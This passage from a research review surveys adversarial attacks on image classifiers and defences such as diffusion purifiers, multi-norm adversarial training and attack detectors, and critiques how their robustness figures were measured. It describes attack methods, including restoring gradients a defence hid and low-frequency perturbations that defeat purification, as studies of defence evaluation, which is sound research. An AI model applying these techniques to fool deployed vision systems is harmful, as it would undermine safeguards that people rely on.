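Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that testing a single purification hides this risk. They also criticised EOT because the gradients from different purifications can conflict, and their average may not help attack any of them. Their attack concentrates on the purifications easiest to exploit. They counted a picture as broken if any of ten purifications led to an error, and on this measure DiffPure's robust accuracy was 22.66%.

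Kassis and colleagues used the same measure with corrected gradients. They also tested a majority vote, in which the system purifies the picture ten times and returns the most common label. In the example above, the majority would be wrong only if at least six of the ten purifications failed, which has a probability of about 0.6%.

| Purifier | Robust accuracy with one purification | All ten must be right | Majority of ten |
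|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 48.05% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | 19.53% | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The first column comes from a 10-step attack and the others from a 100-step attack, which is probably why the vote scores lower than a single purification. The vote is still much safer than a single purification that the attacker can retry against, but it takes ten times as much computation, and DiffPure was already slow.

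An evaluation can also overstate an attack's strength if it records a success as soon as one purification fails, even if the picture would usually get the right label. *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a loss that disrupts the purifier's intermediate pictures, originally reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure. Du and colleagues ran this attack, saved the attacked pictures, purified each of them 50 times and measured 61.57% accuracy. They attribute differences of this kind to recording successes this way.

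A single purification also gives a noisy measurement. Du and colleagues tested the same 60 pictures three times with one purification each and got 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 purifications, the results ranged only from 55.00% to 58.33%. More purifications don't always favour the defender, because they make a picture's usual label more consistent whether or not it is correct.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the treatment of randomness as still under debate. The sensible measure seems to depend on the system. *DiffHammer* considers the case of a login system, which can block someone after ten failed attempts. Kassis and colleagues point out that people who send spam or phishing messages can retry as often as they like. They need the defence to fail only once, so even a test that allows ten attempts is generous to the defence.

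### Can an attack steer the purifier itself?

The usual argument for diffusion purifiers is that their output must look natural, whereas a picture that fools the classifier does not. Kassis and colleagues cite a formula from earlier work for the probability that purifying $x$ produces the picture $\hat{x}$:

$$\Pr(\hat{x} \mid x) \;\propto\; p(\hat{x}) \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{a\,\|\hat{x}-x\|^2}{2(1-a)}\right)$$

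Here $p$ is the density of natural pictures, and $a$ depends on the amount of noise, as in DiffPure's forward process. An output is likely only if it is both natural and close to the input. If adversarial pictures are unnatural, the purifier should almost never produce one.

This holds only if the diffusion model gives the correct score, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. But a neural network computes the score, and a small change to the network's input can make the score wrong. Kassis and colleagues set out to prove that a standard gradient attack exploits this. The probability of a wrong label is an average over all the random paths that denoising might take, so its gradient is the average of the gradients along those paths. Each of these gradients passes through the score network at every step. An attacker who follows the average gradient is therefore looking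 for an input that makes the score network itself move the picture towards a wrong label.

They describe this as the attacker optimising the score network's weights. They mean that the network's behaviour depends on an input the attacker controls, although the weights don't change.

The theorem describes what the attack optimises, but it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. Similar reasoning would apply to any purifier with usable gradients, even one that works well. The evidence that diffusion models are easy to steer comes from the experiments.

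If exact gradients already steer the purifier, as the argument holds, the special techniques of DiffAttack and *DiffHammer* should add little. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented both with corrected gradients and compared them with standard AutoAttack, and the results mostly fit this prediction. Under majority voting, DiffPure scored 39.45% against both AutoAttack and DiffAttack and 38.28% against the *DiffHammer* attack, a difference of three pictures out of 256. GDMP scored 16.8% against AutoAttack. The *DiffHammer* attack was clearly weaker, leaving 25.39%, and DiffAttack was slightly stronger, leaving 14.45%.

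Kassis and colleagues also found errors in earlier programs that were supposed to compute exact gradients. In one, rounding probably caused the score network to receive slightly different time values when the program went back through the denoising steps. A more serious error affected purifiers that use the input to guide denoising. This guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it again, which standard software doesn't do by default.

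MimicDiffusion depends entirely on such guidance because it starts from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the denoising. An attack that ignores the guidance therefore has no meaningful gradient to follow. The reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient and measured 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications. Under the very strict standard that all 128 must give the right label, accuracy was only 2.73%. MimicDiffusion is a clear example of gradient masking, since the high score came from how the software computed gradients and not from any property of the cleaned pictures.

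DiffPure still had 39.45% accuracy with majority voting, so Kassis and colleagues tried a low-frequency attack. Ordinary attacks change each pixel almost independently of its neighbours, and the purifier's noise partly masks such fine patterns. The low-frequency attack uses adjustable filters to spread the change smoothly over neighbouring pixels. It limits LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people, instead of the change to each pixel. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. Accuracy was no better with an adversarially trained classifier, at 0.78%. These figures are not comparable with those at 8/255, because the attack can change individual pixels by more than that.

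### One attack against many purifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested whether an operator can protect a system by keeping its choice of purifier secret. For their attack, PGDTransfer, they computed each perturbation through one purifier, a small diffusion model with three denoising steps, using PGD with 40 steps and five EOT samples. They then gave the attacked pictures unchanged to systems with other purifiers. The test used 500 ImageNet-style pictures and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last column shows an ordinary PGD attack that ignores purification.

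| Target purifier | Errors under PGDTransfer | Errors under ordinary PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 94.2% | 31.4% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 96.2% | 32.8% |
| JPEG compression | 82.2% | 19.4% |
| DiffPure | 63.6% | 6.0% |
| MimicDiffusion | 80.8% | 24.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 58.0% | 5.0% |
| DCDefense | 69.6% | 6.0% |
| SSNI | 91.2% | 6.2% |

The last five purifiers all use diffusion models. The study's average transfer success of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier. For the eight purifiers alone, the average is 79.5%, compared with 16.5% for ordinary PGD.

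Some of these errors may not be due to the attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues say they used only pictures that every system had labelled correctly beforehand, yet they list clean accuracies of 87.0% to 97.8% for the purifiers. DiffPure's clean accuracy was 95.2%, so errors unrelated to the attack could account for at most about five of the 63.6 points.

A more important limit is that every system used the same ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, to which the attacker had full access. The experiment shows that hiding the purifier gives little protection, but it doesn't test what happens when the classifier is secret too. The shared classifier can't fully explain why attacks transfer between purifiers, because attacks computed through the mean filter caused errors on only 7.4% of pictures with DiffPure. The purifier used to compute the attack also matters. Wang, Zheng and colleagues think that a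 strong purifier lets few perturbations through, so those that survive it tend to survive weaker ones too.

This is a problem for systems that pick a purifier at random, as MagNet does with its autoencoders, because they rely on attacks not transferring between purifiers.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for the cause by mapping where each purifier responds to its input. They added five random patterns of ±16/255 to a picture, purified each version ten times, and compared the average output with the purified original. They sorted the pixel values into three groups:

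- purified, where the output hardly changed whatever the noise did;
- smoothed, where the output always moved the same way, although the noise had gone both ways;
- sensitive, where the output still depended on the noise.

Every pair of purifiers had overlapping maps. The purifiers purified fewer places than they smoothed, which suggests that they rarely undo a perturbation and more often push it in a consistent direction. This evidence is indirect, because the maps record responses to random noise, not attacks. A smoothed pixel might also be harmless, since the classifier can tolerate some changes. But the finding fits the attacks above, which succeed by finding changes that still affect the classifier after cleaning.

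The same study found much weaker transfer between adversarially trained classifiers. At 4/255, attacks computed on one of four such networks fooled the others on 5.8% of pictures on average, while direct white-box attacks fooled them on 14.2% to 42.0%. The networks therefore share some weaknesses, but attacks computed on one mostly fail against the others. Attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 transferred even less well, fooling the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of pictures.

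These results also help interpret the earlier experiment by Awad and colleagues, in which attacks from adversarially trained networks transferred very well at a budget of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also saw strong transfer at that budget, with PGD on an adversarially trained network fooling ordinary ones on 78.5% of pictures. They argue that changes this large can damage a picture enough to confuse almost any network, so the transfer rates overstate how much the networks have in common.

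### Do newer purifiers hold up better?

*ADBM* (adversarial diffusion bridge model) adapts the diffusion model to attacked inputs instead of using one trained only to generate clean images. In a later comparison, it had 70.51% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against BPDA with EOT. DiffPure scored 81.40% in the same comparison, but stronger attacks have since cut its accuracy roughly in half. The 70.51% is therefore weak evidence of how well *ADBM* would do against attacks that use exact gradients.

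*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) uses more noise than earlier purifiers, both before and during denoising. To avoid turning the picture into a different object, it adds a correction that steers the result toward a ring around the original. A result closer in than the ring may be similar enough to the attacked picture to keep the wrong label, while one farther out may show a different object. Re-tests of DiffPure in *ADBM* give some support for heavier noise, since robust accuracy kept rising as the noise increased, although clean accuracy fell.

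The new purifier from Nguyen and colleagues takes 29 steps and 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.13 seconds for DiffPure on the same kind of GPU. Fewer steps also make it practical to compute gradients through the entire purifier, which avoids the main fault in DiffPure's original test. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the best earlier purifier in their comparison. This figure could fall in further tests, because AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with EOT against DiffPure.

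They also claim a record over adversarial training, which is doubtful. In the transfer study, an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B kept the right label on 85.8% of pictures under ten-step PGD at the same budget. That attack was weaker, and the pictures were easier because all the compared networks had labelled them correctly before the attack. Even so, the network's overall clean accuracy would have to be below about 52% for 85.8% on these pictures to mean 44.23% or less overall.

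The highest recent claims come from Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*. Their purifier adjusts the picture itself over many rounds. In each round it adds a little noise to one copy and more noise to another, and a diffusion model denoises both. The copy with less noise gives a fine estimate $u_f$, which keeps detail but perhaps also some of the perturbation. The other gives a coarse estimate $u_c$, which loses both. The picture then moves towards the target

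$$u = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

If a pixel is 100 in the coarse estimate and 110 in the fine one, the target with γ = 1.5 is 115. The method deliberately overshoots the fine estimate to restore detail that the coarse one lost. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 slightly improved both clean and robust accuracy in their tests, but at γ = 3 robust accuracy fell to 55.79%.

The best version had 88.57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD with 20 steps and 20 EOT samples. This attack approximated the gradient of the whole purification with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with EOT through the full procedure, the accuracy of the version with two noise levels fell from 88.27% to 71.09%. Both the attack and the gradient changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the gradient alone, but it follows the same pattern as DiffPure.

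A variant that also uses a learned model of adversarial perturbations did much better, at 87.50% under the full attack. It kept 90.10% under the low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues, which reduced a version of DiffPure to zero. But training the perturbation model requires adversarial examples, which most purifiers don't need.

Wesego and Rooshenas checked for gradient masking. Their purifier treats the target as a constant during each update, which could hide part of the gradient from an attacker. Removing this feature lowered the best version's accuracy only from 88.57% to 87.13%. But they used the same approximate attack, so the result can't rule out problems that a full attack would expose.

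The variant's result is surprisingly strong. In the full test, the attack lowered its accuracy by only 3.5 points, from 91.01% on clean pictures, and its robust accuracy was nearly 14 points higher than the best adversarially trained network's. The full test used 128 pictures and the low-frequency test only 64. These samples are too small for precise figures but large enough to rule out a collapse under those particular attacks. MimicDiffusion's 92.67% looked just as impressive, but it fell when another team computed the gradient that its designers had left out.

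## Do these defences hold against attack types they were not built for?

The tests in the last section used stronger attacks but mostly kept the same threat model, an ℓ∞ change of at most 8/255. A real attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit. They can make a larger change, distribute it differently (for example by altering a few pixels heavily), or make a different kind of change, such as rotating the picture or sticking a patch on it. A defence can withstand one of these and fail against another, so the size, norm and kind of change need separate tests.

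### A different size

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with five ℓ∞ budgets, then tested each version at all five with 20-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Budget in training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
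| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

Protection carries over to smaller attacks much better than to larger ones. Training at a budget of 1/255 gave 86.80% accuracy against attacks at that budget but only 20.50% at 8/255, while training at 8/255 gave 80.27% at 1/255. This is because the 8/255 budget includes every change allowed at 1/255, so a picture that withstands all changes within 8/255 also withstands all changes within 1/255.

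Training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy to 84.07%, from 95.09% with ordinary training. This explains why the network trained at 8/255 did worse against the 1/255 attack than the network trained at 1/255. The attack lowered its accuracy by only 3.8 points, compared with 6.3 for the other network, but its clean accuracy was already nine points lower.

None of these tests uses perturbations larger than 8/255. Earlier results suggest that accuracy drops steeply above the perturbation size used in training, since the ImageNet networks that Awad and colleagues trained at 2/255 had less than 13% accuracy at 5/255.

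### A network that takes the budget as an input

A developer who doesn't know how large the attacks will be could train one network for each budget, but would then have to choose between them for every picture. Averaging over several networks doesn't solve the problem. An ensemble with five times as many weights scored 20.13% at 8/255, less than half the score of a single network trained at that budget.

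Hou and Liu's alternative, the threat-conditional network, receives the budget ε along with the picture. It adjusts the output $h$ of each layer as follows:

$$h' = (1 + \Gamma(\varepsilon)) \odot h + B(\varepsilon)$$

Γ(ε) and B(ε) contain a scale and a shift, respectively, for each channel, which is the set of outputs from one filter across the picture. The operator ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A small extra network computes the scales and shifts from ε, and these additions increase the number of weights by only 4.6%. In training, the program draws one of the five budgets for each picture, attacks the picture at that budget, and gives the network the same ε.

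In the second layer, Γ was 0.025 for unaltered pictures and −0.011 at a budget of 8/255. Multiplying a channel output of 2 by 1 + Γ gives 2.05 in the first case and about 1.98 in the second, before the shift. Γ fell in all 16 layers as the budget rose, and Hou and Liu interpret this as a way of damping responses that an attack could exploit.

The network did well when the testers gave it the right budget, but an attacker won't announce one. The fairer test is to fix the setting in advance:

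| Setting given to the network | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack's true budget | 93.85 | 87.46 | 80.49 | 66.36 | 45.16 |
| Always 8/255 | 87.44 | 83.73 | 79.58 | 69.80 | 45.16 |
| Always 0 | 93.85 | 86.60 | 74.50 | 44.93 | 11.68 |

With its setting fixed at 8/255, the network beat ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 by two to four points in every column, so it doesn't strictly need to know the attack's size. Against attacks of 4/255, this setting even did better than the correct one. Knowing the true budget mainly improves clean accuracy, from 87.44% to 93.85%. But if an operator chose the setting for clean accuracy, accuracy against attacks of 8/255 would be only 11.68%, and an attacker who knew the setting would make a larger change. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network still takes the threat level as an input, and they leave estimating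 an unknown level to future work.

Part of the gain comes from varying the budget during training. A standard network trained with varying budgets, but without ε as an input, had about the same clean accuracy (87.59%) as the threat-conditional network but scored six points lower at 8/255 (39.21%).

Hou and Liu also tested budgets that they had left out of training. At 7/255 the network scored 51.35%, compared with 48.70% for ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. All the new budgets they report are smaller than the largest one used in training, so these results cover gaps within the training range but not larger attacks.

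The results were also worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With a larger network, the threat-conditional version scored 21.82% at 8/255 even when given the true budget, while a network trained only for that budget scored 39.61%.

### Why robustness in one norm can conflict with another

The ℓ∞ norm of a change to an input is never larger than its ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, so a network that withstands every ℓ∞ change up to 8/255 (about 0.031) also withstands every ℓ2 or ℓ1 change up to that size. But testers allow much larger changes in those norms, such as 1 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ robustness does not guarantee robustness to changes that large.

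Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data a model cannot have both kinds of robustness. They used artificial data from an example by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has one strong feature that usually matches the label (+1 or −1) and 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label, plus noise.

Suppose one attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06 (an ℓ∞ budget) and another can make changes that add up to at most 2 (an ℓ1 budget). The second attacker has little effect on a classifier that averages the weak features, because a change of 2 is small compared with their typical sum of 300. But the first attacker defeats this classifier, as in the original example. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is safe from the first attacker, but the second can flip that feature from +1 to −1 and make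 every answer wrong.

No classifier can avoid this. If an input is labelled +1 and its strong feature is +1, the ℓ∞ attacker can subtract 0.06 from every weak feature, which leaves the strong feature at +1 and the weak features centred on −0.03. If an input is labelled −1 and its strong feature is −1, its weak features are already centred on −0.03, and the ℓ1 attacker can add 2 to the strong feature to make it +1. The attacked inputs now have the same probability distribution but different labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 100%, and their average is at least 50%, which is what a classifier that always answers +1 gets.

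The proof depends on data with this structure and on budgets large enough to reverse both kinds of feature. It also makes the strong feature a single input value, which an ℓ1 attacker can easily change. In a photograph, the shape of a horse covers many pixels, and reversing it would take a much larger ℓ1 change. Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are far simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

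They proved a similar result for small rotations and shifts. If the features form a grid, shifting the image by up to three pixels in each direction can put the strong feature in any of 49 places. A classifier that uses only one of these places will miss the feature, while one that uses none of them has to rely on the weak features, which an ℓ∞ attack can reverse. With $N$ possible places, the average error is at least ½ minus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the conflict here is nearly complete.

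### Training on several norms at once

The obvious response is to include every attack type in training. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of combining them. For each picture, the program runs one attack per type. The "average" method then minimises the mean of the resulting losses:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(A_i(x)), y)$$

Here $A_i(x)$ is the picture after attack $i$, and $n$ is the number of attack types. The "max" method minimises only the largest of the losses. If an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss to 0.4 and an ℓ1 attack raises it to 1.6, the average method minimises a loss of 1.0 and the max method minimises 1.6. The max method matches an attacker who can pick the best attack for each picture. With either method, generating the attacks during training takes about $n$ times as long as it would for one attack type.

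Ordinary PGD is inefficient in the ℓ1 norm, so Tramèr and Boneh also designed a faster ℓ1 attack. Each step changes only the input values with the steepest gradients, all by the same amount, and then brings the total change back within the budget.

In most of the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training one network against several attack types added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training a separate network against each type. The trade-off therefore appeared on real images, but it was milder than the total conflict in the proof, since the networks kept considerable robustness.

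Results were much worse on MNIST when the network was trained against attacks in all three norms. The network seemed to resist the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training, but it classified only 52% of images correctly under attacks that don't use gradients. Tramèr and Boneh attribute this partly to gradient masking. On black-and-white digits, a network can resist small ℓ∞ changes by in effect rounding each pixel to black or white. Rounding also makes the gradient useless to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, so they find few adversarial examples to train on.

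Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the norms within one attack. At each step, their method tries a move in every norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Their results are hard to compare with the earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of about 7.84, both smaller than in Maini and colleagues' main experiments. Tramèr and Boneh also didn't mention restarting their attacks, so their robust accuracy might have been lower in a stricter test.

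Hou and Liu conclude in their 2026 review of this work that training on several attack types at once still sacrifices some robustness to each.

Even a network that resists every type separately may fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh studied attackers who spend a share β of one budget and the remaining 1 − β of another. If one full attack moves a linear score by $a$ and the other by $b$, the mixture moves it by at most

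$$\beta a + (1-\beta) b \le \max(a, b)$$

so mixing two norms gains nothing against a linear classifier. Their CIFAR-10 networks behaved the same way. But the argument assumes that the two changes simply add up, which isn't true of a rotation. Tramèr and Boneh proved that a mixture of rotation and ℓ∞ noise can beat either one alone even against a linear classifier, and found the same effect in trained networks.

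### A different kind of change

No list of training attacks can cover everything an attacker might do to a picture. Daniel Kang, Max Kaufmann and others built a benchmark from attacks that designers rarely plan for, such as snow and fog placed to mislead the network. Another benchmark, MultiRobustBench, ranks defended networks across many attack types and sizes. Hou and Liu cite Kang's work as evidence that a network trained against one threat does well against that threat but much worse against others.

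Cassidy Laidlaw and others developed perceptual adversarial training to avoid having to list the attack types to train against. It limits the attack by how different the picture looks, as measured by LPIPS, rather than by a norm. LPIPS also set the limit in the low-frequency attack on DiffPure. Faint noise, a slight distortion and a small shift in colour can all fall within the same LPIPS limit, so one training attack could in principle cover all of them. How well this works depends on whether LPIPS agrees with human judgement and whether the training attack finds the worst changes within the limit. An attacker may also be able to exploit mistakes in LPIPS, because it is computed by a neural network.

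The choice of network also matters. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks, each adapted to six small image datasets of subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite views. It tests two training losses (standard adversarial training and TRADES) and three ways of adapting the weights, for 1,440 combinations in total. All the training attacks were ℓ∞ changes of at most 4/255.

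The tests covered five conditions: unaltered pictures, AutoAttack in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and 11 natural corruptions including snow, blur, noise and JPEG compression. Only the ℓ1 attacks, the ℓ2 attacks and the corruptions were new, although the study describes all five conditions as unseen. Unaltered pictures aren't an attack, and the ℓ∞ test used the same budget as training.

The best combination was a large convolutional network, ConvNeXt, pretrained with labels on a large version of ImageNet and adapted with TRADES. Its accuracy averaged about 66% over the six collections and five conditions (a total of 19.79 out of 30). The best medium-sized network averaged 55% and the best small one 53%. On two of the six collections, the best networks exceeded 80% in all five conditions. The averages for the other collections could include a poor result under one type of attack.

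Two findings go against common practice. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, generally did better than the newer attention-based networks. Networks that had undergone adversarial training before being adapted ranked first only when the adaptation was brief or limited to the last layer. When adaptation ran for 50 passes through the data and could change all the weights, the best of them ranked ninth.

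The study also checked whether the same combinations did well under every type of attack. The average correlation between rankings was about 0.80. This is compatible with Tramèr and Boneh's trade-off, because a larger network with better pretraining can improve under every attack at once, even if any single network must still give up some ℓ1 robustness to gain more in ℓ∞. The average also leaves out the sign of each correlation, so a strong trade-off between two attack types would raise it just as strong agreement would.

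These results are for small training sets and for networks with at most about 90 million weights, so they may not hold for larger datasets or networks.

### Do purifiers generalise better?

Designers of purifiers often argue that their method should handle unseen attacks well because it learns what natural pictures look like rather than what attacks look like. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this by testing several purifiers in three norms, including versions of its own purifier built with and without training on attacks.

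Their purifier uses a network that cuts a picture into patches, hides some of them and reconstructs the hidden patches from the visible ones. To fill in one hole in a roll of tape, for example, it gives most weight to a patch showing a similar hole. Dou and colleagues found that an attack too faint to see can shift this weight to distant, unrelated patches, so the reconstruction gets much worse. AMRM-Pure therefore adjusts the picture in small steps that lower the reconstruction error:

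$$x^{s} = \text{Clip}\left(x^{s-1} - \lambda\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x^{s-1}))\right)$$

$L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error, λ is the step size, and Clip keeps the total correction within a limit. The defender runs PGD here, but to lower an error instead of raising one. The basic method needs no adversarial examples. A second version also fine-tunes the reconstruction network with the classifier's loss on ℓ∞ attacks, much as *ADBM* adapts its diffusion model to attacked inputs.

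The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for the stronger AMRM-Pure variant, which reconstructs patches with a diffusion model. The attack was PGD with 200 steps and 20 EOT samples.

| Purifier | Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | ℓ2 of 1 | ℓ1 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | No | 42.20 | 60.80 | 44.30 |
| *ADBM* | Yes | 47.70 | 63.30 | 49.60 |
| AMRM-Pure | No | 50.57 | 64.53 | not given |
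| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | Yes | 62.13 | 73.57 | 65.11 |

None of the purifiers collapsed under a new norm, and all scored higher against ℓ2 attacks than against ℓ∞ attacks. But the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks may be weaker. In the earlier example of a linear score with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can move the score by up to 0.96, an ℓ2 change of 1 by up to 0.55, and an ℓ1 change of 12 by up to 0.12. Real networks respond to some pixels more than others, which helps an ℓ1 attacker, but there is no reason to assume the three budgets are equally hard to withstand.

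A more informative comparison is between AMRM-Pure with and without fine-tuning on ℓ∞ attacks. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy against ℓ2 attacks, which it hadn't trained on, by nine points. Accuracy against ℓ2 attacks rose for both variants of the purifier on all four datasets, by 2 to 9 points. This is evidence against the idea that purifiers generalise well because they assume no attack, since training on one attack should then have made them worse at others.

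Whether purifiers generalise better than adversarially trained networks remains open, because Dou and colleagues left the trained networks out of their ℓ1 and ℓ2 tests. They did compare the two under ℓ∞ attacks, using networks of the same design, and claimed a clear win for the purifier, 75.83% to 63.35%. But they used AutoAttack, which had already proved a weak test of DiffPure. Under the attack in the table, the purifier scored 62.13%, slightly below the trained network's 63.35%.

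There are also reasons to treat the purifier's own numbers with caution. Dou and colleagues give the result for the best version in ℓ2 with a larger classifier as 69.57%, 73.57% and 75.50% in different places. More importantly, each correction uses only the sign of a gradient, which hides the correction from an exact-gradient attack, just as rounding does in JPEG compression. An attacker could get round this by replacing the sign with a smooth approximation, as in BPDA.

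The unseen attacks here are also fairly close to the familiar ones, differing only in norm. Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack, which makes a different kind of change, did much more damage to DiffPure, reducing it to about 3% even with a majority vote. The *TARO* variant that withstood this attack had been trained on adversarial examples.

### Do detectors recognise attacks they haven't seen?

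A detector trained on examples of one attack may learn only the traces that attack leaves. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a detector on one attack and testing it on others. The detector uses no information from the classifier under attack. It reduces each picture to 51 numbers, of which 39 describe how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and nine describe the balance of coarse and fine detail. The other three measure edges, texture and the picture's distance from a set of normal pictures. A separate, small classifier then uses these numbers to decide whether the picture has been attacked.

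Detectors were between 97.8% and 99.85% accurate when trained and tested on the same attack. Accuracy fell to between 86.17% and 99.6% when they were tested on a different one. The lowest figure came from a detector trained on the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes, and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures.

Much of that loss came from using a threshold that suited one attack but was wrong for the other. The detector still ranked the pictures almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.19% in the worst case. An operator can't correct the threshold without examples of the new attack.

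The simplest of the three classifiers tested, a support vector machine (SVM), was the least accurate on familiar attacks but had the highest average accuracy on new ones, about 97%. This suggests the more flexible classifiers had partly learned details specific to one attack.

These tests change the attack only modestly. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack all follow gradients and add faint noise, so they probably leave similar traces. Yang, Liu and colleagues say they kept DAmageNet out of training, yet their results include detectors trained on it. None of the four attacks was adaptive. The 51 numbers come from published formulas, so an attacker could add a term to PGD that keeps them at normal values, as earlier attackers did with other detectors.

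They also offer a proof that a straight boundary can separate clean from attacked pictures in the space of these features. But a detector needs one boundary that works for all pictures, and the proof builds a separate one for each picture and its attacked version, which is possible for any two distinct points.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of attacks, including rotations, patches and blur. Its detector makes a second copy of the picture, with every pixel rounded to a prime number. With two decimal places, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41. A secret bit for that pixel determines whether it becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then finds the picture's nearest neighbours among clean pictures twice, first using the classifier's internal features and then using the rounded pixels. An attack that fools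 the classifier moves the picture to a new neighbourhood in the first comparison but should move it much less in the second. An SVM uses six measures of this mismatch to determine whether to raise an alarm.

The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 pictures, in per cent, that each detector correctly identified as clean or attacked.

| Attack | Prime rounding | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
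| AutoAttack | 97.9 | 82.7 | 74.1 |
| Patch | 98.0 | 67.8 | 57.3 |
| Five altered pixels | 97.0 | 51.4 | 49.4 |
| Rotation by 8 degrees | 95.9 | 52.7 | 49.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 85.7 | 51.7 | 48.6 |

The older detectors did little better than guessing on rotation, blur and altered pixels, although Kaul and colleagues ran feature squeezing with only one of its squeezers. The new detector exceeded 95% on 12 of 13 attacks. It fell short on blur because blur changes both versions of the picture in similar ways.

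These figures don't show how the detector handles unseen attacks, because its SVM learns from attacked examples and the results don't separate the attacks it trained on from the others. High detection of rotation and blur also has a drawback. People often take tilted and slightly blurred photographs, and a detector that flags them would raise many false alarms.

Kaul and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks that tried to keep the two neighbourhoods consistent. Detection fell to between 84% and 90% across three datasets. The attacker knew everything except the secret bits and had to guess their distribution. That is a reasonable assumption if the operator can keep the bits secret, but it makes the test weaker than the white-box tests that other defences had to pass.

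The guarantee in the title is also limited. The main theorem gives a lower bound on the mismatch $M$ that an attack causes:

$$M \ge 2\theta(1-\theta)\,\max(0,\ \gamma - D)^2$$

γ is the gap between the nearer and the farther neighbours in the classifier's features, θ is the share of neighbours on the far side of that gap, and $D$ is the greatest distance between neighbours after rounding. If γ is no larger than $D$, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. An attacker can therefore aim for a picture whose neighbours are all about equally far away.

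### Results side by side

The first seven rows give accuracy under attack (for ConvNeXt, an average that includes unaltered pictures), and the last two give detection accuracy. The datasets and attacks also differ, so the table shows how far each defence has been tested but does not rank them.

| Defence | Built for | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ of 1/255 | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 20.50% |
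| Threat-conditional network, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ up to 8/255, five sizes | ℓ∞ of 7/255 | 51.35% |
| Training on three norms, MNIST | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks with gradients | The same norms, attacks without gradients | 52% |
| Fine-tuned ConvNeXt, six small datasets | ℓ∞ of 4/255 | Unaltered pictures, three norms, natural corruptions | About 66% on average |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | No particular attack | ℓ2 of 1; ℓ1 of 12 | 60.80%; 44.30% |
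| DiffPure with majority vote, CIFAR-10 | No particular attack | Low-frequency changes | About 3% |
| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 of 1; ℓ1 of 12 | 73.57%; 65.11% |
| 51-feature detector, ImageNet pictures | One attack at a time | Other attacks, none adaptive | 86.17% to 99.6% |
| Prime-rounding detector, three datasets | A range of attacks | Adaptive attacks without the secret bits | 84% to 90% |

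## Do the methods work on language models, agents and game-playing systems?

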